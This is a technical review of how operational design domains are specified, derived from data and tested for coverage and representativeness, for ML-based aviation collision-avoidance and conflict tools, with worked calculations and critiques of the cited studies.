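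OpenODD may avoid this problem. One of its formats is the scenario language, which ASAM describes as "constraint-based" and whose constraints can apply to parameters such as speeds and durations. A developer could presumably write the relation there directly. But ASAM also intends users to translate ODDs between formats, and a spreadsheet with columns for minimum and maximum values would lose the relation unless someone added a place for it.

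Whether an ODD is written as a table or a file, it needs a convention for attributes it does not mention. Shakeri makes what he calls a permissive assumption, that the ODD allows all values of such an attribute. The opposite convention, which excludes every unlisted condition, would be unworkable even though it sounds more cautious, because no list is complete and every real situation would fall outside the ODD.

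### Polytopes and their flat sides

A convex polytope is a region with flat sides, each of which represents one linear inequality. In two dimensions it is a polygon without dents. If T is fixed at 4 minutes and v is in knots, the conflict relation becomes d ≥ 5 + v/15. Its boundary is a straight line, so a polytope can represent it exactly, without a stepped approximation.

Nenchev (2025), in *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles*, uses a polytope to describe the ODD of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the vehicle in front. The ODD sets a minimum gap of 5 metres and limits both vehicles to speeds between 1 and 130 km/h. It also requires a time headway, the gap divided by the car's own speed, of at least 0.9 seconds, which at 130 km/h means a gap of at least 32.5 metres. The headway condition has almost the same form as the conflict relation.

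Nenchev points out that not all of this ODD is safe. A car travelling at 130 km/h with an almost stationary vehicle 33 metres ahead satisfies every inequality, but at the maximum braking in his case study, 4 metres per second squared, it would need about 160 metres to stop. Nenchev therefore calculates a smaller safe set of states from which the car can always remain within the limits, whatever the vehicle in front does within its assumed range of acceleration. The safe set differed across three hardware configurations and was largest for the one with the shortest control cycle. Similarly, adding the correct relation to a conflict tool's ODD would not make the ODD match the performance region.

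The flat sides become a limitation when T varies. Suppose two pairs of aircraft are both detected at 40 miles. The first closes at 900 knots with a controller who needs 2 minutes, and the second closes at 300 knots with a controller who needs 6 minutes. Each requires 35 miles, so both should be inside the ODD. A pair halfway between them, also detected at 40 miles, closes at 600 knots with a controller who needs 4 minutes. It requires 45 miles, so it should be outside. A convex polytope that contains two points also contains the straight line between them, so it cannot include the first two pairs and exclude the third. Developers can approximate such a region by joining several polytopes, as Christensen and colleagues note, but each extra polytope adds inequalities to check.

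### Kinds of data around the boundary

An earlier paper, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023), describes an ODD through the data that a learned component may receive, whereas developers of driverless cars usually start from scenarios. It groups parameters under the environment, the operation and the health of the system. The last group is easy to forget, but a conflict tool may be within all its traffic limits while one of the radars that supply it has failed.

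Kaakai and colleagues, like EASA, ask for distributions as well as ranges, and note that the real domain is often only part of the region the ranges enclose. Their example is a component for use during take-off, with altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it and speeds from zero to Mach 0.4. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet is within both ranges, but no runway is that high. They call this point an infeasible corner case. The pair of aircraft at 900 knots and 40 miles is another, because both values are at their limits and the combination is outside the domain.

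The table gives illustrative examples of their categories for the conflict tool, with closing speeds from 300 to 900 knots and the four-minute relation in force.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the conflict tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD | 450 knots at 80 miles |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | 900 knots at 80 miles |
| Feasible corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits, inside the ODD | 300 knots at 40 miles |
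| Infeasible corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits, outside the ODD | 900 knots at 40 miles |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | 950 knots at 80 miles |
| Inlier | Appears to be inside because of a data error | 900 knots at 40 miles, but with the distance recorded in kilometres as 74 and read as miles |
| Novelty | Appears to be inside because a parameter is missing | 450 knots at 80 miles, with one aircraft steering round a storm |

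An inlier is as hard to detect as a novelty because its recorded values look normal. In the example, the tool would calculate that 4.6 minutes remained when the true figure was 2.3. Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking independent inputs to catch such errors.

This scheme has no formula for the boundary. Someone must already know that 900 knots and 40 miles are incompatible to classify the pair as infeasible. Kaakai and colleagues leave a formal version of the categories to future work.

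### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues try to derive the ODD's boundary from data, so that it can reflect relations nobody has written down. In their formal definition, each relation is a condition that is true or false at every point x of the parameter space, and the ODD is the set of points where all the conditions are true. Their method replaces the separate relations with one condition, which depends on how close x is to recorded situations.

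Engineers start with records they accept as inside the ODD. They set some aside for calibration and merge those that differ by less than the resolution of the recording equipment. The remaining records become the anchor points. Engineers keep any records they know to be outside the ODD separate.

A function called a kernel surrounds each anchor point and gives nearby points a local affinity between 0 and 1. Let r be the distance from x to the anchor, measured in kernel widths. The local affinity is then:

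αᵢ(x) = exp(−r²/2)

The affinity is 1 at the anchor itself, about 0.61 one width away and about 0.14 at two widths. Each parameter has its own width, so a kernel can be long in one direction and narrow in another. The method then combines the local affinities of all the anchors:

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x))

If one anchor gives a point an affinity of 0.5 and another gives it 0.4, the combined affinity is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. Simple addition would give 0.9, and a third anchor nearby could push the sum above 1, whereas the combined affinity never exceeds 1. It measures how well the records support a point, not the probability that the tool is safe there.

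The kernel widths depend on the spacing of the data. The largest permitted width is the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, multiplied by the square root of the natural logarithm of the number of anchors. With 1,000 anchors, this is about 2.6 times the median distance, which is enough to bridge the gaps between neighbouring anchors where records are dense. Isolated anchors receive narrower kernels, so a single unusual record brings only a small region into the ODD.

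The method next handles the points known to be outside. Engineers set a maximum affinity for these points, and wherever a point exceeds it, the method shrinks the kernel that contributes most. Suppose the maximum is 0.1 and the point with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 is outside. Halving the square of a kernel's width squares its affinity at that point, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and the combined value falls from 0.7 to 0.55. The kernel with 0.4 now contributes most, and shrinking it reduces the total to 0.37. Two more steps reduce the total to 0.21 and then 0.09, where the process stops. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends after a finite number of steps.

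Finally, the method sets a threshold ζ and counts x as inside the ODD when α(x) ≥ ζ. Engineers decide what share of the records that truly belong inside the ODD they are willing to exclude, for example 10%. With 999 such records for calibration, the method ranks their affinities and takes the 100th lowest as ζ. A future record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. This guarantee does not limit how many unsuitable conditions the ODD may wrongly include.

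### Tests on artificial shapes

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on regions with known boundaries. They drew 1,000 anchors from each region and compared the result with a convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the anchors. The table gives each method's overlap with the true region, which is the area shared by both divided by the area covered by either, so 1 is a perfect match. It also gives the mean distance from wrongly included points to the true boundary. The regions lay in a square with sides of length 10, and the threshold for the kernel method was 0.5.

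| True region | Overlap: kernels | Overlap: convex hull | Mean error distance: kernels | Mean error distance: convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.144 | 0.358 |
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 | 0.107 | 1.043 |
| Banana shape | 0.775 | 0.338 | 0.113 | 1.311 |

The hull does slightly better on the ring because the hole takes up only a sixteenth of the disc around it. But the hull fills in the hole, while the kernel method mostly errs by extending a little beyond the true edges. For an ODD, the hull's error is likely to matter more, because a hole may represent an unsafe combination of altitude and speed, and its interior may be far from any recorded condition.

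On each of the four two-dimensional shapes in the comparison, at least one standard statistical technique was more accurate than the kernel method at ranking points inside the shape above points outside it, though the kernel method was never far behind. The main reasons to use the kernel method are that it produces the same ODD whatever order the records are in, and that engineers can make it exclude points known to lie outside the ODD.

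Results were much worse for a region with five parameters, where the method wrongly included 86% of outside points at a threshold of 0.5. Calibration is therefore essential, and it worked well in tests that included this region. With targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, the calibrated method excluded 0.6–1.1%, 4.9–5.2% and 9.9–10.4% of genuine inside points, respectively. It also excluded at least 93.6% of outside points.

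Christensen and colleagues tried shrinking the kernels around outside points in 72 configurations, and the process met the specified limit in every one. At most 5% of the genuine inside points that had passed the threshold before the shrinking fell below it afterwards.

Sloping boundaries, such as that of the four-minute relation, need more data because the kernels can stretch along the axes of the parameter space but cannot tilt. Christensen and colleagues tested narrow bands at different angles. With 1,000 anchors, the overlap was 0.916 for a band parallel to an axis and 0.744 for the steepest band. In a comparison using 100 anchors, kernels that could tilt did better on sloping bands, but they would be more complicated to calculate and justify.

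### Tests on collision avoidance

The aviation tests used VCAS and HCAS, the vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance components that Werner and colleagues also studied. Christensen and colleagues built an ODD for VCAS from 622,110 anchor points and another for HCAS from 385,925. They then checked each ODD against a reference ODD from earlier research, using a million sample points for each.

At every threshold, over 99% of the samples the method accepted were inside the reference ODD. Accepting every sample would have given 79% for VCAS and 74% for HCAS. But at the threshold calibrated for 10% wrongful exclusion, the method accepted only 59% of the points inside the reference ODD for VCAS and 46% for HCAS.

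This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to new records that resemble the old ones. Many of the sample points were spread evenly over the permitted ranges, large parts of which the recorded encounters had never entered. More data of the same kind would not have helped much. In a separate comparison at a very low threshold, 5,000 randomly chosen VCAS anchors gave almost the same result as the full set of 622,110. To extend the ODD, developers would need records of different encounters.

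These tests provide little evidence of whether the method can discover relations, because both reference ODDs consist only of ranges. Christensen and colleagues tested a combination of conditions in one further VCAS experiment, excluding encounters in which the aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and no more than 8 seconds from their closest approach. A convex hull wrongly included 54.7% of new points from this region. The kernel method included 4.2% when it had no anchors there, and 0.55% when it also received the region's records as outside points. It can therefore preserve a gap in the data that a hull would fill. However, an expert who knew about this region could have excluded it with one line in a YAML file.

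Angles and parameters that never vary also need care. HCAS uses angles, and the kernel calculation treats −179 degrees and 179 degrees as far apart although they differ by only 2 degrees. In the VCAS data, the other aircraft always flew level, so its vertical rate could not help to distinguish one record from another, and Christensen and colleagues removed it from the calculation. The kernels would therefore give an encounter with a climbing aircraft the same affinity as an otherwise identical encounter with a level one. To exclude the climbing aircraft, the developer would have to keep "vertical rate zero" as a separate limit.

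### Expert rules and operating records

Even experts can leave out interactions between parameters. The conflict tool's designers might have had good reasons for both the 900 knots and the 40 miles, but the figures perhaps came from different teams, and nobody may have multiplied the speed by the time available and compared the result with the distance. The reference ODDs for VCAS and HCAS contain no relations either. That may be adequate for research on a simplified system, but it shows that specialists readily settle for a list of ranges.

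Operating records capture interactions that nobody thought to write down, but they show where people have operated a system, not where it is safe. Christensen and colleagues note that the derived ODD includes unsafe conditions that occur in the data and leaves out valid conditions that don't. Suppose the records include fifty pairs of aircraft that closed at 900 knots from 40 miles, all of which controllers resolved with seconds to spare. Unless someone labels these records as outside the ODD, they become anchor points and bring that dangerous combination of speed and distance into it.

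The records also reflect controllers' own precautions. If supervisors always split a sector when it reaches 15 aircraft, the records contain no examples of 16, and an ODD derived from them will stop near 15 regardless of how many the tool can handle. Recorded traffic is therefore good evidence of current practice, but it cannot by itself show which of that practice's limits the tool needs.

The kernel method still needs human judgement, chiefly to decide which records count as inside the ODD and which as outside. Christensen and colleagues have not tested how the method behaves when some labels are wrong, or when conditions change between development and use. They present the derived ODD as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, intended to support expert knowledge rather than replace it.

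They also describe the result as interpretable, which is true only in a limited sense. An engineer can trace an affinity back to the anchors that produced it, and the score could serve as a live monitor. But a controller could not see from an affinity of 0.991 against a threshold of 0.992 why a recommendation should be ignored. A controller can understand a written relation such as "at least four minutes before loss of separation" and could check it with simple arithmetic. The written relation is also easier to maintain, because changing T from 4 to 5 minutes alters one number, whereas with the kernel method someone would have to relabel the records and derive the ODD again.

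Comparing an expert's ODD with a derived one requires a measure of agreement. Christensen and colleagues propose calling two ODDs similar if they generate the same set of outputs, apart from differences on regions of zero volume. This is a weak test for an advisory tool such as VCAS, because a tiny ODD in which all nine possible advisories occur would count as similar to one that covers every encounter in the airspace. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the definition ignores how often each output occurs and how much it matters for safety. The overlap between the two ODDs is more informative, especially if engineers also examine where they differ.

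Finding these disagreements is probably the best use of a derived ODD. If part of the written ODD contains no anchors, nobody has operating evidence for it, and the developer must either obtain some or withdraw the claim. If many ordinary records fall outside the written ODD, a range may be too narrow. Kaakai and colleagues similarly recommend that engineers analyse outliers from service and update the domain where necessary. For the conflict tool, engineers could plot the pairs that controllers resolved too late, along with the acceptable pairs, on a chart of closing speed against distance. If a sloping line mostly separates the two groups, an expert can recognise the four-minute requirement as the reason and add the relation to the written ODD.

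## Generating test scenarios inside the domain and measuring coverage

To test a tool, engineers choose points inside its ODD, turn each point into flight paths, run them in a simulator and record the tool's advice. They then look for parts of the ODD that no run has entered and generate more scenarios there, but deciding when to stop is hard.

### Choosing points inside the domain

The simplest way to generate scenarios is a grid, which covers every combination of selected values for each parameter. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, a grid requires 100 runs for two parameters, 100,000 for five and 100 million for eight.

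In Latin hypercube sampling, engineers choose the number of runs, N, in advance. They divide each parameter's range into N equal strips and place the points so that each strip contains exactly one. For the conflict tool, with closing speeds from 300 to 900 knots and detection distances from 40 to 100 miles, six runs give strips of 100 knots and 10 miles. The last column shows the distance that the four-minute relation requires at each speed.

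| Run | Closing speed (knots) | Detection distance (miles) | Distance required (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 75 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 450 | 55 | 35.0 |
| 3 | 550 | 95 | 41.7 |
| 4 | 650 | 65 | 48.3 |
| 5 | 750 | 85 | 55.0 |
| 6 | 850 | 45 | 61.7 |

Run 6 is outside the ODD. If the engineers discard it, they have no test above 800 knots and none below 50 miles. They can instead swap the distances of runs 1 and 6, which gives 350 knots at 45 miles and 850 knots at 75 miles, both inside the ODD. Such repairs become harder with many parameters and relations, and engineers may have to draw far more points than they need and keep only the valid ones.

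Pairwise combinatorial testing instead requires every value of one parameter to occur at least once with every value of each other parameter. Five parameters with ten values each have 1,000 such pairs, and one run contains ten of them, so about 100 runs might be enough, compared with 100,000 to test every combination. But pairwise tests can miss a danger that depends on three parameters together. For example, an aircraft that is 600 feet below another and climbing at 1,500 feet per minute will reach the other's height in 24 seconds, and the two will collide if they also meet horizontally at that moment. Pairwise tests could include each pair of values for height difference, climb rate and time until the aircraft meet horizontally, but never combine the three values that produce the collision.

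Engineers must also turn each chosen point into flight paths, and one way is to work backwards from the closest approach. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) does this to test a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. It draws the features of each encounter uniformly from set ranges and calculates straight paths to match. The miss distances are so small that every encounter would end in a near mid-air collision if nobody acted. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines this event as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Every such run tests whether the tool prevents a collision. But the best advice is never to do nothing, so these runs cannot show how often the tool raises needless alarms.

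The generator in *Aircraft Conflict Resolution* starts from fixed layouts, such as a circle, a rhombus or a grid, and their three-dimensional versions. Users can add random deviations to the aircraft's velocities and set the maximum deviation. The layouts make it easy to compare algorithms on the same problem, but traffic in an ordinary sector rarely looks like them.

### From a domain description to automatic runs

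*Automated Scenario Generation from Operational Design Domain Model for Testing AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that automates these steps for a tool that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. The framework derives an ODD from a concept of operations, then generates scenario files from the ODD. It created 1,800 files, each describing a near mid-air collision between two aircraft, and ran them in the flight simulator FlightGear. It then logged the tool's advice and compared it with requirements the team had set beforehand.

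*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, a later paper by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), describes how this series of experiments worked. Software generated random trajectories that began about 55 seconds before the closest approach. About 30 seconds before that approach, an automatic function turned the tool's advice into a manoeuvre, so the runs tested the advice under the assumption that the pilot always follows it.

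Running many automatic tests is useful only if software can also judge the results. Testers call the rule that separates a pass from a failure a test oracle. For collision avoidance, the limits of 100 and 500 feet provide much of the oracle. A conflict tool for controllers needs a more complicated oracle that also checks the rest of the traffic and the next sector.

Lukić, Sprockhoff and colleagues (2023) proposed an iterative method in which engineers generate scenarios from a model, run them, monitor the parameters and the tool's output, and then adjust the parameters for the next round. They too left the choice of oracle to future research. They illustrated the method with an object detector that looks for other aircraft. Its initial ODD covered Boeing 737s up to 100 feet above or below the user's own aircraft, with a combined speed of up to 500 knots.

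In the first run, the other aircraft was 100 feet higher and the combined speed was about 400 knots. The detector found the aircraft in three of the eight log entries. The team raised the altitude difference to 200 feet, and the detector again succeeded in three of eight. They then widened the ODD to a range from 100 feet below to 200 feet above.

Two runs at one speed are very thin evidence about the detector and cannot support a range of 0 to 500 knots. The detector also missed the aircraft in most entries of both logs. The misses came at the beginning and the end, so position along the flight path probably mattered, although the stated ODD omits it. Lukić and colleagues call the implementation a minimal working example and would stop the loop when detection performance changes by less than a threshold they admit is currently arbitrary. Their loop can collect evidence, but it needs a separate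 rule for how much evidence justifies changing the ODD.

### Completeness and representativeness

EASA wants test data to be complete and representative. Complete data cover all the relevant combinations of conditions in the ODD, and representative data contain those conditions in the proportions that the ODD prescribes. The table gives four items from EASA's concept paper as Stefani and colleagues interpret them.

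| Item | What it asks of the applicant |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | State the required quality of training, validation and test data, including both properties |
| DM-07-2 | Show that the data follow the prescribed distribution, for example with a statistical test |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the test data cover the whole component ODD, with enough of both properties |
| LM-16 | Cover pairs of ODD parameters in combination |

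Suppose that 95% of the conflicts in a sector involve crossing tracks and 5% are nearly head-on. A thousand tests divided equally between the two types cover both, but include ten times as many nearly head-on conflicts as the sector's traffic would produce. A thousand conflicts drawn from live traffic would have about the right proportions. But if some dangerous type occurs once in 10,000 conflicts, a sample of that size has a 90% chance of missing it. Engineers would need about 30,000 conflicts for a 95% chance of including at least one example.

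CEA-List's *Automated generation of test scenarios for autonomous vehicle safety* (2024) cites a warning in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, that random tests may not be representative enough and that tests of the most common situations may miss rare, dangerous ones.

EASA has not settled how much of either property is enough. The first task in MLEAP, which EASA ran from May 2022 to May 2024, addressed both. A separate report by EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, proposed dividing the component ODD into subspaces and checking that each contained enough examples. In its case study, however, the subspaces came from only two categories, mission pattern and operating environment, and the check consisted of looking at a chart.

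### Counting cells in a collision-avoidance domain

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, measure completeness by counting covered cells. They divide each parameter's range into bins, and each combination of bins forms a cell. A cell is covered once it contains a data point from an executed scenario. Coverage is sufficient only when it reaches 100%.

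The method first shortens the list of cells that need tests. Engineers can group parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, provided they check that the grouping does not hide a difference that matters for safety. They then examine how the remaining parameters depend on each other and can remove cells that are physically impossible. A purely statistical relationship can show that a cell is rare, but the certification authority would have to agree before engineers left it out.

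The case study is VerticalCAS, called VCAS above. The team treated its five inputs as the component ODD.

| Input | Range | Original bins | Bins counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to the user's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
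| Previous advice | 9 advisories | 9 | 1 |

The original bins give 55,296,000 cells. The team reduced the previous advice to one bin because that variable does not describe the encounter's geometry. They did the same with the other aircraft's vertical rate because that aircraft always flew level in their scenarios. This left 192,000 cells.

Two physical constraints shortened the list further. To come within 100 feet of the other aircraft's height, the user's aircraft has to close the rest of the gap in the time that remains. Its maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute is 53.3 feet per second, so with τ seconds left, the largest height difference that can still lead to a collision is:

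h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 · τ)

With 10 seconds left, the bound is 633 feet. An aircraft 900 feet higher is too far away to collide, so its cell needs no test. The bound reaches the full 1,500 feet when τ = (1,500 − 100)/53.3, or about 26 seconds. With more time than that, a collision is possible from any height in the range.

The other constraint removes diverging encounters, in which the user's aircraft is below the other and descending, or above it and climbing. The two constraints together leave 76,416 cells. Applying the formula to the cells shows that the height bound alone leaves 152,832, exactly twice as many.

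The team compared the list with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The rows covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) before the constraints were applied, and 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 (2.62%) afterwards. The constraints therefore removed more than two thirds of the cells that the data had reached. This is probably due to the design of the experiments, in which the simulated aircraft began its avoidance manoeuvre about 30 seconds before the closest approach and then flew away from the other aircraft's height.

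The low figures are not surprising, because nobody had designed these simulations for coverage. The list of empty cells is the useful result, since engineers can turn those cells into new scenarios. Covering every required cell seems manageable. Each one-second slice with more than 26 seconds left contains 1,600 required cells, so if a run enters about one cell per slice, full coverage needs at least 1,600 runs. At one minute per run, that is about 27 hours of simulated flight. The same calculation for the original 55,296,000 cells gives 921,600 runs, or 640 days.

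### What the reduction leaves out

Stefani and colleagues conclude that their method reduced the number of cells by about 60% without discarding any safety-relevant combination. The 60% covers only the reduction from the constraints, a factor of 2.5. Fixing two inputs had already reduced the number of cells by a factor of 288, so the claim that no safety-relevant combination was discarded must also hold for that step.

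It is doubtful that the previous advice can safely be left out of the reduced list. The network takes it as an input so that its advice stays consistent from one moment to the next. To test whether the tool tells a pilot to climb and then, five seconds later, to descend, testers have to control what it advised before. But in the reduced list, one run covers a cell whatever the previous advice was, so the tests could reach 100% coverage without a single case in which the tool had already told the pilot to climb.

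The other aircraft's vertical rate raises a similar problem. The height bound excludes an encounter with 10 seconds left and the other aircraft 1,000 feet higher. But if the other aircraft can descend at 3,200 feet per minute while the user's climbs at the same rate, the gap can shrink by 1,067 feet and a collision is possible. The team notes that the bound would then have to use the sum of both rates. The rule about diverging encounters would also need correcting, because a user's aircraft descending at 500 feet per minute appears to be moving away from one above it, but the gap is closing if the higher aircraft is descending at 2,000. The count is therefore valid only for a component ODD in which other aircraft fly level, although the table of inputs allows them to climb and descend. The team's later paper resolves the contradiction by setting the other aircraft's vertical rate to zero.

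Even when the other aircraft is flying level, a diverging encounter can become dangerous if the tool gives the wrong advice. Suppose the other aircraft is 600 feet higher, the user's aircraft is descending at 600 feet per minute, and their closest approach is 30 seconds away. Without intervention, they will be 900 feet apart vertically at that point. But suppose the tool wrongly recommends a climb and the pilot takes 5 seconds to react, during which the gap grows to 650 feet. The pilot then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute for the remaining 25 seconds, gaining 625 feet and ending up 25 feet below the other aircraft. The constraint assumes that the present motion will continue, although the tool is meant to make pilots change it.

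The height bound does not have this weakness, because it allows for the fastest possible climb or descent whatever the tool recommends. It does omit some cells at the edge. The published total matches a calculation that keeps a cell only if its centre is within the bound. For example, an aircraft 140 feet higher with 0.9 seconds left is within the bound, but the centre of its cell is not. Keeping every cell that the bound touches would add about 1,100 cells, or 1.4%.

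All this is fairly easy to correct. Keeping the diverging encounters would double the list to 152,832 cells, and restoring all nine previous advisories would increase it to about 1.4 million. Pairwise coverage, which LM-16 anticipates, would need much less testing, since the original five inputs have only 19,280 pairs of bins. But it could miss dangerous combinations of height, vertical rate and time, so covering every combination seems right for this tool. For an ODD with dozens of parameters, that would be impossible without much more drastic grouping, and the team has not yet tried its method at that scale.

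### Comparing test data with a target distribution

The August 2026 follow-up addresses representativeness. Stefani and colleagues first choose a target distribution for each parameter. Their preferred sources are, in order, real operations, reference simulations, physical assumptions and expert judgement. For collision avoidance, encounter models could supply some of these distributions. Eurocontrol's *Revised Encounter Model for Europe (CREME)*, for example, has a variant for safety studies of collision-avoidance systems in current traffic. In the follow-up, however, Stefani and colleagues used expert judgement and engineering assumptions because their purpose was to demonstrate the method.

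The team began with the chi-squared test, which EASA names as one option. The test asks whether the difference between the observed and expected counts could be due to chance. With enough data, it rejects even tiny differences. It rejected the times to closest approach in the VCAS data, although they were almost perfectly uniform. The team therefore measured the size of the difference instead. If pᵢ is the target share of bin i and qᵢ the share in the data, the two measures, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Cramér's V, are:

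D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

V = √( Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ )

D and V are both zero for a perfect match. If half of the aircraft in a sector should be flying level but 90% of those in the test data are, D is 0.51 and V is 0.8. The team proposes rating a match at least good if D is below 0.15 and V is below 0.2, and failing it if D reaches 0.5 or V reaches 0.4. EASA has not set any limits.

| Parameter | Target | Bins filled | D | V as published |
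|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative height | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| VCAS: own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| HCAS: distance | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| HCAS: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
| HCAS: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
| HCAS: other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
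| HCAS: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

The team's criterion requires every bin to contain data and both measures to be within their limits. Four of the eight parameters meet it. Two of the four are times, which are uniform almost automatically because the simulator records data at regular intervals as the aircraft approach each other.

The relative heights show why coverage alone is not enough. The data fill about 90% of the bins, but most of the data lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spreads out towards 2,800 feet in both directions. The poor match may be due to the target, as the team acknowledges that it assumed the broad normal distribution and that realistic encounters concentrate near small height differences.

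D also depends on the share assigned to empty bins. A share of zero would make D infinite, so the team uses one in a million. Each empty bin with a target share of 1% then adds about 0.09 to D. Five such bins add 0.46, which is almost enough on its own to fail a parameter.

The published values of V seem too small. For small differences, V² should be about twice D, which gives a V of 0.22 for the HCAS distance, ten times the figure in the table. The values for the HCAS times are too small by the same factor. Dividing chi-squared by its 99 degrees of freedom as well, which the paper's formula does not do, would produce this error. Correcting V would raise it to about 1.7 for the relative height, which would then fail on both measures. The apparent disagreement between D and V, which the team explains by their different sensitivity to empty bins, would largely disappear. The HCAS distance would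 no longer meet the criterion either.

The procedure checks representativeness first and completeness afterwards, because data added to correct the proportions would change which combinations the set contains. But if engineers then add one run for each of 74,415 empty cells to complete the set, they give rare conditions far more weight than they have in live traffic, and the set may stop being representative. Engineers can avoid this conflict by keeping two test sets, or by recording how often each cell occurs in operation and weighting the results accordingly.

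### Adding probabilities to the domain

Weighted results need a model of how often each combination of conditions occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes including that model in the description of the ODD. Its example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and whose supplier promises 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs, measures 94%, and would accept the product. Another reverses the numbers, measures 86%, and would reject it, although both did their work correctly. With the German ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

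The same arithmetic applies to the sector with 95% crossing and 5% head-on conflicts. If a tool fails in 0.1% of crossing conflicts and 2% of head-on ones, a test set with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 1.05%. In live traffic, the rate would be about 0.2%. Engineers can correct for this without repeating the tests by weighting the results for each type by its share of conflicts in live traffic.

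Describing every combination of four seasons, four times of day and five temperature classes separately would take 80 numbers, which is too many. Wiesbrock would instead specify how often each season, time and temperature occurs, which takes 13 numbers, and add a function that says how temperature depends on the other two. An algorithm then calculates a joint distribution that agrees with the frequencies and the function. If someone later adds a temperature class, the algorithm recalculates the rest.

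One demonstration of scenario generation models a railway in which each track has three to seven sections of different length and curvature. These sections tend to be longer and straighter on high-speed lines. The model also includes signals, stations, woods and roads with moving cars. The software draws random descriptions from this model and turns them into simple simulations. The AI-LOK research project used scenarios from a rudimentary version of the software as prototypes for testing a rail object detector.

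The railway example shows that such a model is practical to write, but several of its probabilities are simplifications. For example, cars in the model do not slow down as they approach a crossing. Any failure rate calculated from this kind of model depends on such assumptions, so engineers would have to compare it with operating data before relying on it.

Wiesbrock also derives how many tests are needed. Suppose a tool may fail in at most a share p₀ of cases, and its true failure rate is p, which is lower. Let α be the accepted risk of rejecting this good tool, and β the risk of accepting one that fails at the rate p₀. The number of tests is then:

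n ≥ (z₁₋α · √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β · √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.28 for a risk of 10% and 1.64 for 5%. With p₀ = 1%, p = 0.5%, α = 10% and β = 5%, the formula gives about 2,600 tests. With a limit of one failure in a million and a true rate of half that, it gives about 26 million.

An acceptable average can hide a group of cases with a much higher failure rate. Wiesbrock gives the example of a detector that is allowed to miss a person on the tracks once in 100 million cases. If it almost never missed people with light skin, it could meet this limit on average while missing people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. He therefore wants developers to show that the limit holds for each group. For the same reason, nearly head-on conflicts would deserve their own limit in a conflict tool.

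He objects to combinatorial testing because it ignores how often conditions occur. This is a good argument against using such tests to estimate a failure rate, but a weaker one against using them to find failures. A dangerous combination that occurs once in a million flights is very unlikely to appear in a few thousand representative tests, but a list of cells shows that it hasn't been tested.

### What a run without a failure proves

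Under the coverage criterion, one run is enough for a cell. To see how little this proves, suppose the tool fails with probability p in each of n independent runs. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives an upper limit on the failure rate of p ≈ 3/n with 95% confidence, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The earlier limit of 1% for 300 tests comes from this rule.

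| Runs without a failure | Upper limit of the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

For a network that always gives the same output for the same input, the failure rate of a cell is the share of situations in it that lead to bad advice. A tool can therefore pass a single run even if it fails in 19 out of 20 similar situations. VCAS cells are 30 feet high and one second long, and a boundary between good and bad advice could run through one. Wiesbrock suggests dividing the ODD until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each cell, but concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically.

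To show a failure rate below 1% in each of the 76,416 cells, engineers would need 299 successful runs per cell, or about 23 million in all. Even then, if the tool failed 1% of the time in every cell, about 3,800 cells would, by chance, show no failures.

If one run succeeds in each of the 76,416 cells, the average failure rate over all cells is below about 0.004%, with 95% confidence. But this average weights every cell equally, while encounters in live traffic are spread unevenly across cells. If most real encounters fall into 100 cells, only the 100 runs in those cells are relevant to them, and those runs show only that the average failure rate there is below about 3%, at the same confidence level.

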